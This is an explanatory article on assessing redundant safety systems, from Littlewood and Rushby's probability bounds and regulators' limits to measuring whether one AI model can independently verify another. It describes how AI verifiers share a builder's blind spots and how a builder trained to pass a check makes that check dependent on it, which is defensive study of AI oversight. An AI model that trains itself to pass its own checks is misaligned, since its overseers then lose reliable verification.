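Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which an assessor may multiply two probabilities without testing for joint failures. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

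Let A be the complex system and pA the probability that it fails on a random demand. Let B be the simple one and pB the probability that it has any fault that could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. Both then fail only if A fails and B has a fault, so

probability that both fail ≤ pA · pB

The multiplication is valid here because whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, so another fallible system would be more likely to fail on it too, but the difficulty of the demand does not affect whether B has a fault. For two systems that are both known to have faults, the assessor would also need the covariance of their difficulty functions, as in the Littlewood-Miller model.

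Assessors know neither probability exactly, and their doubts about the two can be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts with an extra term, C, the probability of a cause that defeats both systems:

probability that both fail ≤ C + pA · pB

With C at 1 in 100,000, pA at 1 in 1,000 and pB at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers reduce pA and pB to 1 in 10,000 each, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the bound stays just above 1 in 100,000. Common causes then account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

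They also describe a rule by Littlewood and Povyakalo for assessors who can give only a level of confidence. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for pB can be 85% sure that the product is below 1 in 100 million.

A second neural network does not qualify as B, even if its architecture is different. Its developers normally know that it makes errors, so pB is 1 and the bound is pA, the same as without a backup. Even if the network made no errors in testing, it would be too complex for anyone to check completely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict the product to cases where B is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A second network may still catch many errors, but an assessor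 has to measure how many.

B can be simple when engineers can define the danger in simple terms. For example, a transformer might plan the movements of a robot arm while a small circuit cuts the power whenever the arm leaves its permitted area. No comparable circuit could detect a wrong medical answer. The circuit may also stop the arm unnecessarily, because either system can trigger a shutdown on its own.

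The weakest part of the argument is the value of pB. Littlewood and Rushby concede that nobody has experience in assigning such probabilities, and they chose 1 in 100 as a cautious example.

An incident they describe shows why C matters. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London emptied the tanks feeding two of its engines, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers between tanks gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could issue a warning. However, the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still counted one of them as working. So although the device was independent of the fuel computers, whether its warnings were used depended on their status.

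### What safety regulators accept

Nuclear engineers often make backup systems differ in what they measure as well as in how they work. One system may monitor temperature and another pressure or flow, so that one misleading reading does not cause both to fail. The Sizewell B power station also pairs software with hard-wired equipment. Two language models that read the same text do not differ in either way.

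British assessors limit how much reliability an operator can claim from such differences. According to Littlewood and Rushby, they commonly accept no claimed failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, and a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. An operator who multiplied two error rates to get 1 in a million would therefore be claiming more reliability than assessors normally accept.

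Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, can estimate common-cause failures in industrial plants with the beta-factor model, using a smaller β for diverse equipment. The method covers only hardware failures, so engineers can't use it to estimate how often two neural networks will fail together because they learned the same error.

Aviation rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. The most critical functions must also fail no more than about once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby cite a group of certification experts from Europe and the Americas who doubted that careful development alone could justify such confidence in complex software. The group suggested diverse implementations or simple designs as additional protection.

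In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that covers machine learning. It advises developers who duplicate a function to make it more reliable to take particular care that the improvement is real, for example by checking that components required to be independent have uncorrelated errors. EASA does not specify a maximum correlation or a number of tests. Because the check is about errors, a transformer and a recurrent network presumably would not pass just because they compute differently. Many of the pairs of language models that researchers have measured so far would fail because their errors are correlated.

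Aircraft developers can sometimes use a less demanding process for parts that back each other up. EASA does not allow this for the parts inside a machine-learning component, although separate machine-learning components may be developed to different levels of rigor. It also says it will initially reject machine learning in the two most critical classes of airborne equipment. EASA would therefore not currently approve a second network for such equipment, however different its architecture.

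This guidance may change. EASA (2026) invited comments until August on a draft that extends it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations without a person present. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that AI tools may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Much then depends on whether a second model that misses the same errors would count as independent.

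### A proposal to measure independence

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, takes up this problem for software that AI models write, protect and test. He points out that a common standard for software verification, IEEE 1012, defines independence in technical, managerial and financial terms. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still use the same model. He therefore proposes to measure independence separately for each pair of builder and verifier, with the ratio

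ρ = share of outputs with a flaw that escapes / (builder's flaw rate × verifier's miss rate on other flaws)

The "other flaws" are flaws that someone planted without using the builder. Suppose the builder writes 1,000 programs and 200 have a security flaw. The verifier misses 20% of the planted flaws but 45% of the builder's (90 of 200). Then ρ is 0.09 / (0.2 × 0.2), or 2.25. A ρ of 1 indicates independence, and a value below 1 means that the verifier catches this builder's flaws more often than planted ones. If the testers also planted 200 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 1.6 to 3.1, so chance alone would not explain the overlap.

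Ghanem lists six things that two models can share: training data, model lineage, training methods and vendor, tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a different vendor changes only some of these. He recommends measuring ρ separately for each type of flaw, because a verifier may be independent of a builder on memory errors but not on access rights, and measuring it again after every update.

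He argues for using non-learned checks wherever they exist. A static analyser applies fixed rules to code, and a fuzzer runs a program on many unusual inputs and checks for crashes. Neither shares a language model's learned habits. A mathematical proof can go further and show that a program meets its specification in every case.

These checks cover only what their designers defined. A fuzzer that looks for crashes will miss a data leak that causes no crash, and an analyser cannot determine which employees should be allowed to see a salary. A proof also depends on its specification and on assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Ghanem therefore leaves people to decide what the software should do.

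### Does the ratio measure independence?

The ratio can exceed 1 even if the builder and verifier have nothing in common, because a capable builder may avoid obvious mistakes and leave only flaws that are harder to find than the planted ones. To check this, testers could give the same flaws to an unrelated verifier. If it also misses 45% of the builder's flaws and 20% of the planted ones, the builder's flaws are harder to find. If it misses about 20% of both, the first verifier probably shares the builder's blind spots. Replacing the first verifier would help only in the second case.

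A poor verifier can also look independent. If it misses 90% of planted flaws, ρ cannot exceed 1.11, even if it misses every flaw the builder makes. A ratio close to 1 is therefore a reason to use a verifier only if the share of escaped flaws is low.

Even a check that is not learned can become dependent on the builder if the builder is trained to pass it. Suppose an analyser catches half of all planted flaws, and a developer trains the builder until its programs pass that analyser. The remaining flaws are the ones the analyser misses, so ρ rises to 2. Developers who want to use the analyser as an independent check should keep it out of the builder's training.

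Ghanem reports no experiment and presents his main claims as hypotheses. One is that a vendor's name predicts ρ worse than measured overlap in data, lineage and training does. He would consider it refuted if the vendor accounted for most of the variation between pairs. The regression by Kim and colleagues offers some support, because developer, architecture label and accuracy together left most of the variation on the Hugging Face questions unexplained. But those questions were multiple-choice, and the result may not hold for finding flaws in code.

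### A worked assessment

Suppose a gas company uses a transformer to sort customers' written reports into four levels of urgency. It wants to add a state space model, trained on the same text, as a check. A dispatcher would read any report on which the two models disagree. The transformer is wrong on 2% of reports and the state space model on 3%, and the company will accept both being wrong on the same report in at most 1 of every 1,000 reports.

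If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.02 × 0.03, or 6 reports in 10,000, which is within the limit. But a phi correlation of only 0.017 between their errors would reach it. To stay within the limit, the state space model may be wrong on no more than 5% of the reports that the transformer gets wrong.

The assessor should first find out what the models share besides the text. If the state space model learned from the transformer's answers, or if both learned from the same hastily written labels, the company can fix that before paying for tests.

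The tests should then start with the cheapest one that could rule the pair out:

| Order | Test | Result that counts against the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 ordinary reports | 12 or more joint failures |
| 2 | the same reports with a second transformer as the checker | the second transformer shares no more of the first one's errors than the state space model does |
| 3 | long, unusual and recent reports, each as a separate group | a joint error rate above the limit in a group that could become common |
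| 4 | deliberately altered reports | alterations that fool both models much more often than random changes do |

In the first test, independent models would have six joint failures on average, and 12 or more only about 2% of the time. Someone has to check the shared errors by hand, since some may come from mistakes in the answer key. With 60 joint failures, the state space model would be wrong on 30% of the transformer's 200 errors, phi would be 0.23, and the company could stop testing.

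A good result in the first test is not yet enough. To show with 95% confidence that the joint error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company could accept at most four joint failures in 10,000 reports, and an independent pair would meet that limit only 29% of the time. With 100,000 reports, the limit would be 83 joint failures, and an independent pair would almost certainly meet it.

The second test shows whether changing the architecture reduces the overlap in errors. The second transformer should be trained on the same text from different starting weights, and it should be about as accurate as the state space model, because accuracy affects overlap. If the second transformer is wrong on 60% of the first transformer's errors and the state space model on only 30%, the new architecture has halved the overlap, but the first transformer and the state space model are still far from independent. With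 only 200 errors, a difference between 33% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

The third test needs extra reports of each kind. Suppose 1% of reports are long, and both models are wrong on 5% of the long ones. Long reports cause 5 joint failures in every 10,000 reports overall. If their share rose to 10%, they would cause 50, five times the company's limit. One group should describe someone opening and closing several valves in turn, since transformers and Mamba models have the same theoretical weakness in tracking such changes. Another should hide an important detail early in a long message, where a recurrent model may lose it.

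For the fourth test, the assessor should build attacks against each model separately and then against both at once. If the joint attack usually succeeds, the pair offers little protection against anyone who can study both models.

Once the system is in use, disagreements between the models reveal many errors, but never those where both choose the same wrong level. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree. If they find no errors in a sample of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 agreed answers are wrong. When the models disagree, the dispatcher should choose a level before seeing either answer, because people tend to adopt a machine's answer after seeing it.

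The company could also add a fixed rule that sends every report with a gas-detector reading above a set value straight to the emergency team. The rule is simple enough for engineers to check completely, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument could apply to it. But it would miss a report from a customer who has no detector and writes only that the kitchen smells odd.
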